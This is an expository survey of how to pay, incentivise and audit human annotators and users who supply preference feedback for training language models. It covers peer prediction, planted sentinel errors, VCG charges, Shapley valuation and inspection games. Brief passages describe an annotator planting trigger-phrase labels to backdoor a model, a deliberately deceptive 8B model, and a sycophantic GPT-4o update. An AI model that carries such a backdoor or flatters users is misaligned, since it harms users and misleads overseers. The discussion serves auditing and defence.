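Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports compare with other raters' reports, so it needs no golden questions. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) treats each report as a forecast of what another rater will say. For example, suppose half of all items are truly A and half truly B, and raters see the truth 80% of the time. A rater who sees A should expect another honest rater to report A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. When the rater reports A, the system assigns the rater this forecast and pays more the closer it is to the other rater's actual report.

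If the payment is 1 minus the squared error, an honest report of A earns 0.78 on average, while a false report of B earns 0.65. Each rater therefore does best by being honest if the others are honest, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. Miller and colleagues note that the payments can be scaled up to compensate raters for their effort. But this example has a more profitable equilibrium, in which every rater reports A without looking. Each rater then earns 0.90, because the 68% forecast of an A is always followed by an A.

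Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the reward for such blind agreement. Two raters label one item in common, and each also labels an item that the other doesn't see. The payment is

agreement on the shared item − agreement on the two different items

where agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0. Two honest raters with 80% accuracy agree on the shared item 68% of the time. On different items they agree 50% of the time, by chance. Their average score is therefore 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Raters who always say A score 1 − 1 = 0, and those who flip coins score 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

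If careful judgement costs a rater 30 cents per shared item and the other rater is also careful, a full point must be worth more than $1.67 to make care worthwhile. If the other rater is careful only half the time and otherwise flips a coin, the careful rater's average score falls to 0.09, and a point must be worth more than $3.33. If all the other raters flip coins, no payment of this kind makes care worthwhile.

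The scheme runs into more trouble when raters' honest preferences differ. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer warm replies, 20% prefer curt ones, and the warm reply appears as answer A half the time. A rater who honestly prefers curt replies agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on 20% of shared items and scores 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. The same rater would score +0.30 by pretending to prefer warm replies, and would average 0 by answering without looking at the replies.

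Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a way to pay raters fairly even when they hold minority views. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than raters predicted on average. For example, if they predict that 10% of people will prefer curt replies and 20% do, that preference scores well even though most people don't share it. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so they expect other raters to underestimate how common it is. Prelec proved that truthful answers maximise the expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority. However, using this method for preference labels means asking an extra question about every pair of responses and having many people label each pair.

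Raters can also beat Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule by coordinating on something other than quality. If everyone picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is A half the time, they always agree on shared items and agree half the time on different ones, so each scores 0.50, almost three times what honest raters get. Consulting the same chatbot has the same effect. Pairing raters at random stops two friends from conspiring, but it doesn't prevent these shortcuts, because raters can take them without arranging anything with each other.

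Peer prediction also commonly assumes that raters start from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They proved that a large and varied enough pool of participants can make honesty approximately the best choice even when starting beliefs differ. However, their participants are language models, and they use the scores to train or evaluate those models. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been made deceptive regained most of its lost truthfulness after training on such scores. This is encouraging for AI feedback, but it is no evidence about how paid annotators would respond, because models don't get bored or work for money.

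### When annotators can copy an AI

Bonuses for accuracy become very expensive when an AI has already suggested a good answer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). Suppose the developer pays a bonus b for each correct answer, the AI is right with probability a, and checking its suggestion costs the annotator $1 worth of effort and always succeeds. An annotator who checks earns b − 1. One who copies the suggestion earns b × a on average. Checking pays only if

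b > 1 / (1 − a)

The bonus must therefore exceed $5 when the AI is right 80% of the time, $100 at 99%, and $1,000 at 99.9%. At 99%, finding one mistake takes 100 checks on average. That is $100 worth of effort, but the developer pays about $10,000 in bonuses because nearly every answer is correct and earns one. Checking only one answer in ten doesn't help, since the bonus on each checked answer would have to be ten times as large.

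A fine would cost the developer much less than a bonus. If annotators were fined a little over $100 for every mistake, checking would be worthwhile for them at 99% accuracy, and the developer would only have to cover the $1 of effort. But someone earning $15 an hour can't afford such fines, and few people would accept a job with that risk.

People may rely on AI advice even more than this calculation predicts. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes people as systematically over-relying on AI, even when their own judgement would have been better, and identifies common incentive structures as one cause. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative article summarising Bastani and Cachon's work, gives employers the uncomfortable options of limiting their use of AI, accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable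 system because it keeps people alert. It also recommends AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, so that people know where to look for mistakes.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extended the result to other payment rules. With any rule that rises linearly with accuracy, the average payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − a). With more complicated rules, including those that reward agreement between annotators, it must still grow without limit, but the proven minimum rises only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − a). Going from 80% to 99% accuracy multiplies that minimum by 2.9, compared with 20 for linear rules.

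The proof for complicated rules also requires a single rule to work at every level of AI accuracy. A developer that knows the accuracy can pay much less by tying one bonus to a whole batch. Suppose it pays $160 if all 100 answers in a batch are correct, and nothing otherwise. If the AI is right 99% of the time, an annotator who copies every suggestion wins the bonus 37% of the time and earns about $59 on average. An annotator who checks every answer earns $60 after subtracting the $100 cost of checking, so a risk-neutral annotator will check. The developer pays $1.60 per answer instead of $100.

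This contract would work very badly for preference labels. If the developer's answer key has a 1% error rate, an annotator who answers all 100 items correctly would still lose the whole bonus 63% of the time. The developer also needs to know the right answers to all 100 items, although it could hide them among a larger number of ordinary ones.

### Planting mistakes

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose making the AI wrong on purpose in a small share of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks.

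1. For each task, the developer decides at random, with a known probability ρ, whether it will be a sentinel task.
2. In a sentinel task, the annotator sees an incorrect AI suggestion. The developer can alter a good suggestion or reuse a real mistake that somebody has already corrected, so it knows the right answer.
3. In all other tasks, the annotator sees the AI's normal suggestion. The developer announces ρ and the bonus but doesn't reveal which tasks are sentinels.
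4. The annotator decides how carefully to check each suggestion.
5. The developer pays a bonus b for every sentinel task the annotator gets right. The other tasks earn only the base pay.
6. The developer sets the sentinel tasks aside when it analyses the labels.

If checking costs $1 and always succeeds, the annotator will check when ρ × b is more than $1. With ρ at 5%, the bonus must exceed $20, and the average cost is a little over $1 per task. The AI's accuracy doesn't appear in this condition, so the same bonus works at 80% and at 99.9%. When annotators can choose how thoroughly to check, they add effort until

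ρ · G(b) · s′(e) = c′(e)

where e is effort, s(e) is the chance of catching a mistake, c(e) is the cost of the effort, and the primes mark the change from a little more effort. Raising either the bonus or the share of sentinels makes annotators check more thoroughly.

The method fails if annotators can recognise a sentinel before doing the work, because they will then copy the AI's suggestion on everything else. Partial recognition does less damage. If annotators believe that an ordinary task has a 4% chance of being a sentinel instead of 5%, a bonus of more than $25 is still enough. Sentinels are hardest to recognise when they reuse the AI's past mistakes, since these look exactly like the mistakes annotators are supposed to find. Invented mistakes are easier to produce in large numbers but may be too obvious. Yin and colleagues argue that this matters little in work such as proofreading,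 where finding a mistake takes most of the effort and fixing it is easy. That is true only if annotators have to read just as carefully to find the planted mistakes, because otherwise the bonus rewards skimming.

The researchers tested the method on simulated annotators. The task was to estimate averages and other statistics from a limited number of human labels, for instance how many Americans approved of Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election. Their full system, which also chooses which items are most worth labelling, needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to reach the same precision on the survey data, and about 70% less on data about proteins. It still did better when the simulated annotators valued the bonus at only 25 to 75% of what the developer assumed. The simulations don't show how real people would react to being tricked for 5% of their working day.

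Planted mistakes are harder to use with preference labels, because they require an answer that is clearly wrong. A developer could take a golden question and show the annotator an AI verdict that favours the worse answer. This would reveal who copies the verdict without reading, but it wouldn't work when the two answers are close in quality.

The method also works better for AI assistance that the developer provides than for chatbots that annotators use in secret. OpenAI can plant a false suggestion in its own labelling software but not in a rival's chatbot. To test annotators who use such chatbots, it would have to find questions that the chatbots get wrong and replace those questions as the chatbots improved. Yin and colleagues warn that choosing questions this way can make the test items differ from ordinary ones.

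### What annotators' employers use

Human review is the best-documented of these methods in current use. Liu and colleagues describe it as the industry default, and both OpenAI's contractors and Handshake AI's experts check other people's work. Yin and colleagues cite papers from 2010 and 2011 on using golden questions to screen workers, weight their labels and decide bonuses. Few vendors publish their contracts, so it is unclear whether vendors today tie bonuses to golden questions in preference data.

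Survey designers often repeat questions to check for consistency, but basing annotators' pay on such checks is still only a proposal, as is using the results to set pay on a sliding scale. Peer prediction has been in the literature for more than twenty years but has not become a known way of paying for preference labels. Sentinel bonuses are newer and have been tried only in simulations. However, the conditions that make them useful already exist, because two widely used labelling platforms, Labelbox and Label Studio, let people correct AI suggestions.

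For many contractors, the strongest incentive is probably the threat of losing the job. This works much like a pass-or-fail bonus, except that what's at stake is future earnings, so annotators can be expected to reduce their effort towards the standard that reviewers enforce. OpenAI's reviewers look for outward signs of AI use, so a contractor can let a chatbot do the work, rewrite a few sentences, wait ten minutes before submitting, and meet that standard without having judged anything.

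## Charging for influence and buying feedback from users

Bonuses for careful work don't stop a careful annotator from lying to steer the model, and they don't reach the users whose clicks also serve as training data. A developer can also charge people for the changes their reports make to the model, which discourages lying. It can buy feedback from sellers who compete on price, or give contributors a share of the value their feedback creates, mainly for fairness.

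### Paying for the loss to others

Suppose three groups of hospital staff share a chatbot, and the supplier can train it as model A or model B. Group 1 would gain $6,000 from A and nothing from B. Group 2 would gain $2,000 from B, Group 3 would gain $3,000 from B, and neither would gain anything from A. If the supplier picks the model with the higher total reported gain and charges nothing, every group has a reason to exaggerate how much it would gain.

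The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, removes that reason. Each group pays for the loss its report causes the others:

payment = what the others would have gained without the group − what they gain with it

A wins by $6,000 to $5,000. Without group 1, the others would have got B and gained $5,000. With A they gain nothing, so group 1 pays $5,000 and is still $1,000 better off. Groups 2 and 3 pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them. If A had been worth only $4,000 to group 1, claiming $6,000 would have meant paying $5,000 and losing $1,000, while an honest claim would have cost nothing. Group 1 can't get A more cheaply by claiming less, because the price depends only on the others' claims. The supplier has to keep the $5,000, because if it passed the money on to groups 2 and 3, they would inflate their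 claims to collect more.

Unlike the truthful median method, which needs no payments, this rule accounts for how strongly people feel. In the earlier 70/30 example, with 100 people and each unit of utility worth $1, B wins by $300 to $70, and nobody pays because no single report changes the result. One member of the majority could still get A by claiming $232, but would have to pay $231 to gain $1.

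### One model for several groups

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapted the rule to a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members, w. The company trains the model that maximises

Σ w_i v_i − penalty for drift from the starting model

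where v_i is the average reward that a member of group i gets from the model's answers. To set a group's payment, the company works out the best score the other groups could have reached with a model trained without that group, and subtracts their score under the actual model. Both scores include the drift penalty, which the standard VCG rule leaves out.

Suppose two groups have one member each. Group 1 gives detailed answers a reward of 1 and brief ones 0.5, while group 2 gives detailed answers 0 and brief ones 1. The starting model writes each kind half the time, and the penalty for drifting from it has weight β = 0.5.

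| Group 1's report | How often the model gives detailed answers | Value to group 1 | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 27% | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Claims that brief answers are worthless to it | 50% | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Without payments, group 1 gains 0.12 by lying. With them, it loses 0.06.

Sun and colleagues proved that under these payments, each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. Without payments, any group that gets some value from every answer, but more from some than from others, can gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer. With the usual drift penalty, these payments are essentially the only ones that make honest reporting best for every group. The company can add a fixed fee or discount, but it can't change the part of the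 payment that depends on a group's own report.

The guarantee weakens gradually when the company measures rewards imperfectly. If each reward is off by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards. For 1,000 members and an error of 0.01, that is 20 units, or 0.02 per member. The method doesn't work with MaxMin-RLHF, because it relies on maximising a sum, while MaxMin-RLHF protects the worst-off group.

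The experiments used Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups, one that valued harmlessness and one that valued humour. In another version, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted good summaries overall. A group could exaggerate its size or its disagreement with the other group. Both lies benefited the group that told them when there were no payments, but not when payments were charged. The theorem nearly guaranteed that payments would remove the benefit, so the result without payments is more informative. It shows that even crude lies, one of which requires no knowledge of the other group, can move a real language model in the liar's favour.

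Calculating the payments requires an extra training run for each group, to find out what the others would have got without it. Three hospitals might afford that, but a developer that charged 10,000 annotators individually could not. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The developer can use versions of the model that it saved during the main run, which requires no extra runs but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the developer owing money to some groups.

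### Charging annotators

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to annotators who give each answer a probability instead of picking one. In its example, an annotator who wants answer A to get 60% achieves exactly that by reporting 87%, much as one of the three raters did in the earlier formality example.

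To prevent this, Park and colleagues choose the result that minimises the total distance from everyone's reported opinions. They charge each annotator for the extra distance their report creates between the result and the other annotators' opinions. For example, suppose two of those three raters want 0.4, the third wants 0.6, and distance is measured as the squared difference. If everyone reports honestly, the third rater loses 0.018 because the average isn't 0.6, and pays 0.009. Claiming 1.0 moves the average to 0.6, which removes that loss but raises the payment to 0.080.

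Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose such charges as a tax, or that a company like OpenAI could use negative payments. Annotators would probably resist these charges as they would fines for mistakes, but a developer could preserve the incentive by paying everyone the same extra amount and deducting each annotator's charge from it. The paper's experiments test personalised and combined reward models, not the charges.

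More seriously, the charge encourages honesty only from people who care what the model does. If the third rater never uses the chatbot, honestly reporting 0.6 still costs them 0.009, while reporting 0.4 costs nothing. A paid annotator with no interest in the model would therefore do best by guessing what the others will say, and the developer would lose the honest disagreement it was paying for. The charge suits users and client companies much better than contractors.

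The payments also become tiny in a large pool. If 999 raters wanted 0.4 and one wanted 0.6, the honest dissenter would pay about 1/220 of what the third rater pays. Hao and Duan object that settling payments with mobile users for every query is costly, so their method adjusts annotators' weights instead.

### People who can't name a price

Few users could say how many dollars a warmer chatbot is worth to them. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) calculate VCG payments from comparisons between options rather than from stated dollar values. Their example is an electricity grid that pays households to shift their laundry or heating to other hours. A household may not be able to put a price on a three-hour delay, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers.

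The grid operator selects informative pairs of schedules, fits a Bradley-Terry model to each household's choices, and uses the estimated costs to decide who shifts what and how much each household gets. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons it makes, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves the possible gain. If ten features determine the costs, this guarantee requires more than 55 comparisons per household. The researchers tested the method in simulated electricity markets, not on language models.

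The method also assumes that the operator knows how consistently each household chooses. This is a big assumption because the Bradley-Terry model infers strong preferences from consistent choices. If Ann always picks the warmer answer and Ben picks it 80% of the time, Ann may care more about warmth, or she may just be more decisive. The payments depend on which is true, but the operator can't tell from the comparisons alone.

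### Rich groups and fake accounts

VCG measures benefits in money, so it gives richer people more influence. In the example with detailed and brief answers, suppose a dollar matters half as much to group 1 as the rule assumes. The group then gets 0.61 if it is honest and 0.64 if it lies, so it lies. Even if everyone is honest, a wealthy person may offer $1,000 for a chatbot that shares their politics, while a poor person who cares just as much can offer only $20.

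Sun and colleagues' method limits this by scaling each group's rewards, for instance so that its favourite answer always scores 1. But the scaling also removes much of the information about how strongly people feel. In the example with 100 people, A would now win by 70 to 30, although B would bring far more total benefit. The problem is also less serious in their setting, because the groups share core values and split the cost of a service. Departments of one company could reasonably settle a dispute over the length of answers this way, but the method would be much harder to justify for a public chatbot's answers about abortion.

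Participants can also collude. Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers one group that lies alone. In the example with 100 people, two members of the majority could each claim that A is worth $300 to them. A would then win by $668 to $300. Neither would pay anything, because A would win even without either one's claim, and the minority would lose $300. One person with two accounts could do the same. A ceiling of $10 on each claim would help, since at least 27 people would then have to collude to get A for free. But a ceiling does little against someone who can open 27 accounts, so the developer also has to verify participants' identities.

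### Buying answers at auction

Auctions can also help a developer buy feedback. Suppose three experts would write a rubric for no less than $40, $55 and $70. Each secretly names a price, and the developer hires the cheapest expert but pays the second-lowest price, which is $55 if they all name their minimums. The cheapest expert would still be paid $55 after asking for $50, and would lose the job by asking for $60. This is a Vickrey auction, the simplest case of VCG. It gives experts a reason to name their true minimums but doesn't measure how carefully they will work, so an expert who plans to rush can win by asking for less.

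*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) uses an auction to buy answers from language models rather than judgements from people. Four models each answer a prompt and declare the quality of their answer. The developer keeps the two answers with the highest declared quality as a training pair and pays both models according to the lower of the two declarations.

Zhang and Duan say that this makes honest declarations the best strategy, but the runner-up's own declaration determines what it earns. If the models declare 100, 80, 60 and 40, both winners earn 80, but if the runner-up declares 99 instead, both earn 99. The proposed protocol uses an answer's length as its declared quality, which would reward long answers.

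The experiment assumed honest declarations. It used about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with four answers that GPT-4 had scored. The usual method pairs the best answer with a random one of the other three, while the simulated auction paired it with the second best. With a quarter of the data, the auction's pairs produced a better model than the usual pairs. With all the data, and extra weight on pairs with a large gap in quality, the auction's model won 49 to 50% of its comparisons with models trained in other ways.

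The auction's pairs used more tokens on average, because better answers tend to be longer. Even so, the auction produced the best model for a given budget, up to about 15 million tokens of answers. But no model placed a bid in the experiment, so the results support choosing better answers but don't show that an auction is a good way to do it.

### Finding the careful users

The developer pays almost nothing for users' votes but can't easily check them. Users write their own prompts, so the developer can't slip in golden questions or ask for the same comparison twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing users answers from two models of different quality. Users who click at random should choose the stronger model's answer half the time, and careful users should choose it more often.

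This is the same coin-flip model used for careless annotators. Here, η is a user's level of care, and μ is the share of comparisons in which careful users prefer the stronger model's answer.

If μ is 0.74, a fully careful user will choose the stronger model about 37 times out of 50, and a user who clicks at random will choose it about 25 times. Chance typically shifts either count by three or four. A user who chooses it 31 times, halfway between these counts, has an estimated η of 0.5.

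The developer can calculate this without reading any of the answers, but it has to know μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be careful all the time if μ is 0.6, or only a fifth of the time if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. Their algorithm then alternates between estimating how care varies across all users and estimating each user's level of care.

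The researchers tested this on 400 simulated users who each compared 50 pairs. The careful choices came from a reward model and the others from a coin flip. They trained Qwen2.5-7B either on all the votes or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most careful, then measured how often the trained model beat the original.

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, users who seemed careful | Win rate, users selected by their true level of care |
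|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped only when the models differed in quality. A moderate difference worked as well as a huge one, so developers wouldn't have to show people terrible answers. The right number of users to drop depends on how many are careless, since a stricter filter also discards more good data.

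The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, but real users may not. If the stronger model writes long answers, the filter will remove the votes of a careful user who prefers short answers and keep the votes of a user who skims and picks the longer one.

Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive users with credits or badges. That would give users a reason to read the answers, but also a reason to guess which one came from the stronger model instead of choosing the one they prefer.

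### Yupp

The start-up Yupp paid ordinary users to compare answers from hundreds of models and sold the anonymised feedback to AI companies. It launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors, according to Yespress. *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, a review in Tom's Guide, put the earnings at roughly $1 to $5 an hour. Yupp paid through virtual scratch cards with random amounts, so two equally useful judgements could earn very different sums, and users were rewarded for taking part whether or not they read the answers.

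Yupp attracted 1.3 million users but announced in March 2026 that it was closing. According to Yespress, the founder explained that AI companies now wanted data from experts and data for agents, which made Yupp's evaluations "increasingly less critical". Failory, a newsletter about start-ups, adds that people tire of comparing answers and mostly want one system that works. Yupp's growth suggests that many people will compare answers for very little money, but developers apparently weren't willing to pay enough for the results, at least once they could get experts' judgements or their own users' votes.

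### A share of the value

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued in 2018 that society should treat data as labour. On this view, people who produce useful data deserve pay for it, even if they produce it while using a free service. A single user has no bargaining power against a large company, so the researchers suggested that users could negotiate through unions.

Payments to users for their feedback might be small. If OpenAI had set aside $1 billion a year for the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025, each would have received $2 a year. Paying only for feedback that improves the model would divide the money among fewer people, but the company would have to measure each contribution.

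The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a standard way to divide a joint gain. Add the contributors one at a time, record how much each improves the result on joining, and average over every possible order. With n contributors, contributor i receives

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other contributors, |S| is the number of contributors in S, and v is the quality of a model trained on a set's data.

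Suppose vendor X's labels alone raise a model's win rate by 10 points, vendor Y's alone raise it by 8, and both together raise it by 12. X's labels add 10 points if they are added first and 4 if they are added second, so X's share is the average, 7. Y's share is 5. The shares always add up to the total gain.

But vendors can manipulate the result. If X submits the same labels again under another name, and the copy doesn't change the model, X's two accounts and Y get 4 points each. X's total therefore rises from 7 to 8.

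Calculating these shares normally requires a separate model for every combination of sources, or 511 models for nine sources. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) train only nine, one on each source, and record how much each source changes the log-probability of every answer. If training is ideal and uses a method such as direct preference optimisation, these changes add up, so they can calculate how a model trained on any combination would rank a given set of answers.

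Real training is not ideal, so they checked the calculation on nine sources of preference data and four small models. Its errors were at most twice the differences between repeated training runs of the same model. They then used three reward models to value the sources. The values were broadly similar, but with one reward model, two sources, ShareGPT and UltraChat, had values clearly different from the others. A vendor's pay would therefore depend partly on which reward model the developer chose.

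Nine large sources are also much easier to value than millions of users. For single labels, researchers use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. The influence of label i is

−(gradient of the test loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of label i's loss)

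The gradients show how each loss changes with the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the test examples.

The calculation is computationally demanding because each label's gradient contains 42 million numbers. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which cuts the storage for 15,000 labels from about 2.4 terabytes to 4 gigabytes. They then changed some of Anthropic's preference labels to favour long or flattering answers, and their method was better than GPT-4o at finding the altered labels.

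The method did less well as a basis for pay. People examined 100 of the original labels it had flagged and judged 47 to be wrong, so a developer that docked pay for every flagged label would penalise annotators for about as many good labels as bad ones. The results also depend on the test examples. If these favour concise answers, an annotator who honestly prefers detail will seem to harm the model. Having a second person review the flagged labels before anyone loses money would be safer.

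## Auditing feedback data and the developers who use it

Bonuses, deductions and shares of the value all depend on someone checking the feedback people submit. An auditor can examine the labels, the annotators, the reward model, or the developer's choice of signals (which kinds of feedback it trains on and how much each counts). Each has its own faults, so a developer can do well on three and badly on the fourth.

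| What to audit | Who could do it | What they would need to see | What they could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | A second expert, or any researcher if the labels are public | The prompt, both answers, the label and the annotators' guide | Wrong labels, or a habit of rewarding length or flattery |
| Annotators | The vendor, the developer or a labour inspector | Who gave which label, how long it took, repeated items, hiring tests, pay and time limits | Guessing, copying from a chatbot, sabotage, a lopsided pool |
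| Reward model | Anyone who can submit answers for scoring | Scores for answers of the auditor's choosing, and the drift penalty β | A preference for flattery, length or one group's views |
| Choice of signals | A regulator, a court or a hired auditor | The weight on each signal, test results and the discussion before release | Usage taking priority over users' interests |

The GPT-4o update would probably have passed an audit of its labels, because users really had clicked thumbs-up. The update went wrong because OpenAI gave those clicks too much weight and had no test for sycophancy. Outsiders learned of both problems only because OpenAI chose to explain them.

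Auditors can learn more from labels when they know who gave them. Casper and colleagues describe an annotator who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, which could teach the model to misbehave when it sees that phrase. Suppose this annotator plants 50 such labels among 100,000, and an auditor rereads 1,000 at random. About 60% of the time, the sample will contain none of the 50, and a single one would look like an ordinary mistake. The pattern is much easier to see when the labels are sorted by annotator. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how feasible such attacks are.

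Rereading also has limits. In an experiment they cite, people with unlimited time to check machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

A reward model is easier to test, provided the developer gives access to it. The auditor can write a frank and a flattering answer to each of a few hundred prompts and count how often the flattering one scores higher. But the scores don't show how the finished model will behave, because the drift penalty β determines how much training amplifies a difference in scores.

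### An early disclosure list

In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed what companies should disclose to the public, auditors or both when they use RLHF for high-stakes or safety-critical purposes.

- For human feedback, the company would describe the data from the model's first round of training, how it selected and trained evaluators, how it chose the examples they judged, what type of feedback they gave, and how it checked quality and agreement. If the examples came from users of a public application, it would also explain how it guarded against poisoned data.
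- For the reward model, it would give the loss function, say how it modelled disagreement between people, and report test results, including attempts to make the reward model fail.
- For the finished model, it would report similar tests, including tests for risky abilities such as deceiving people.
- For the system as a whole, it would report audits, the failures it expects, and its plans for monitoring and correcting them.

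The item on disagreement is revealing because a company that treats disagreement as noise is treating the 30% who strongly prefer answer B in the earlier example as mistaken.

The list omits annotators' pay and deadlines, even though the same paper warns that payment per example encourages people to cut corners. It also omits the weight on each reward signal and the usage figures a company looked at before a release. OpenAI could have completed every item in April 2025 without mentioning how much thumbs-up clicks counted. Casper and colleagues point to a separate proposal for regular reports on the components of the reward, which would cover some of these omissions.

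They accept that publishing some technical details could spread dangerous capabilities and suggest showing those details privately to auditors. They also mention that the US Federal Trade Commission had asked OpenAI similar questions, but only in response to problems with ChatGPT.

### What developers disclose now

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of human preference data for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. For the newest models, even the balance between human and AI feedback is unknown.

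Developers were more open about some aspects of annotation in 2022. OpenAI published the instructions it had given InstructGPT's annotators and reported, according to Casper and colleagues, that roughly half of the annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic reported that 68% of the evaluators it hired were white, compared with 82% of the initial pool. Outsiders know about OpenAI's current contractors largely from documents that Cox obtained.

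Some of the secrecy comes from contracts. Lambert reports that vendors' default terms often prohibit buyers from releasing what they make with the data. Vendors have reason to want this, since they can't sell labels that anyone can download. Vendors' statements also need checking, because some have listed companies as customers without ever working with them.

Privacy is a better reason to keep feedback data secret. Project Lily's prompts come from real conversations, and removing the username doesn't make a conversation anonymous if the user has described their divorce in it. It is better to have an auditor review data like this under a confidentiality agreement than to publish it.

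### What outside audits have found

Researchers can audit only what somebody has released. Ghafouri and colleagues could identify annotators who contradicted themselves because their data showed which ratings came from the same person. Min and colleagues could check Anthropic's labels because the company had published them. Their method selected suspicious labels for people to check, so the share judged wrong doesn't estimate the error rate of the whole dataset.

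Auditors need access to a reward model to audit it. Elle and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found biases in reward models other than the private ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, so their findings don't show how those private models behave or how developers combine them with other signals.

Language models could make auditing labels much cheaper. But in three older experiments cited by Casper and colleagues, people and AI disagreed up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. A label is therefore worth rechecking when a model disagrees with it, but the disagreement alone is a poor reason to delete it.

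Alsagheer and colleagues recommend systematic audits of annotators' consistency, based on their experiment with ten people. The group that did badly on the rationality test repeated only 45% of its verdicts in the second round, which is oddly low given that it agreed with the expert 66% of the time. People who agree with the expert that often, and judge afresh in each round, should repeat at least 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of their verdicts. Chance could explain the difference in such a small group. One psychology PhD student wrote the entire answer key, so any mistakes in it would count against the participants.

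### The inspection game

Auditing takes effort, so whoever does it is also tempted to skip it. Game theorists call this situation the inspection game.

Let g be what an annotator gains by skimming a batch of labels without getting caught, and P what the annotator loses if an audit catches it. If the developer audits a share a of batches, skimming is worth

(1 − a)g − aP

on average, compared with 0 for careful work. The annotator is indifferent when a = g / (g + P).

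Suppose an annotator saves $20 worth of effort by skimming a batch but ends up $180 worse off if caught. The annotator is then indifferent between skimming and working carefully at an audit rate of 20/200, or 10%. An audit costs the developer $15, and catching a skimmed batch prevents $100 of damage, so auditing pays only if annotators skim more than 15% of batches.

In equilibrium, the developer audits 10% of batches and annotators skim 15%. If the developer never audited, all annotators would skim, which would make auditing worthwhile. Auditing every batch would waste money because nobody would skim.

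If the penalty rises to $380, the equilibrium audit rate falls to 20/400, or 5%, but annotators still skim 15% of batches, because that share depends on what an audit costs and saves the developer. If they skimmed less, the developer would stop auditing. Audits and undetected skimming together cost the developer $15 per batch with either penalty.

If automatic checks with golden questions cut the cost of an audit from $15 to $3, the skimming rate falls to 3%. Letting the developer keep the penalties would also reduce skimming, but it would give the developer a reason to falsely accuse annotators of skimming.

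The result changes if the developer can commit to an audit rate in advance. At an 11% rate, skimming loses the annotator an average of $2 per batch, so an annotator who cares only about money won't do it. The developer pays $1.65 per batch for audits instead of losing $15. A harsher penalty now also saves the developer money, because a 6% audit rate is enough when getting caught costs the annotator $380.

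A commitment to review annotators' work is hard to keep. If reviewers find no problems for three months, someone is likely to propose cutting their budget. Golden questions, which have known answers, are a fairly good safeguard because the developer mixes them in before the annotator starts and can't later decide to skip the check. A developer could also pay for a fixed number of reviews in advance, or have an outsider choose which batches to review.

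Real annotators rarely know the audit rate, and many would work carefully without any audits, so the 15% is only an illustration. Even so, the game gives reason to doubt that threats of dismissal alone reduce chatbot use. Their effect also depends on how closely reviewers keep checking the work.

### Who pays the auditor

Regulators and developers play the same game. A regulator that inspects only when it expects to find something will inspect less as fines rise. A fixed audit schedule avoids this, but someone has to pay for it, and if the developer hires the auditor, the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient.

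Suppose an audit firm earns $300,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a damning report has a 50% chance of ending the contract, issuing one costs the firm $750,000 on average. Suppose also that hiding a fault would cost the firm $5 million in fines and lost business if anyone found out. A firm that cares only about money will then hide the fault whenever the chance of discovery is below 15%.

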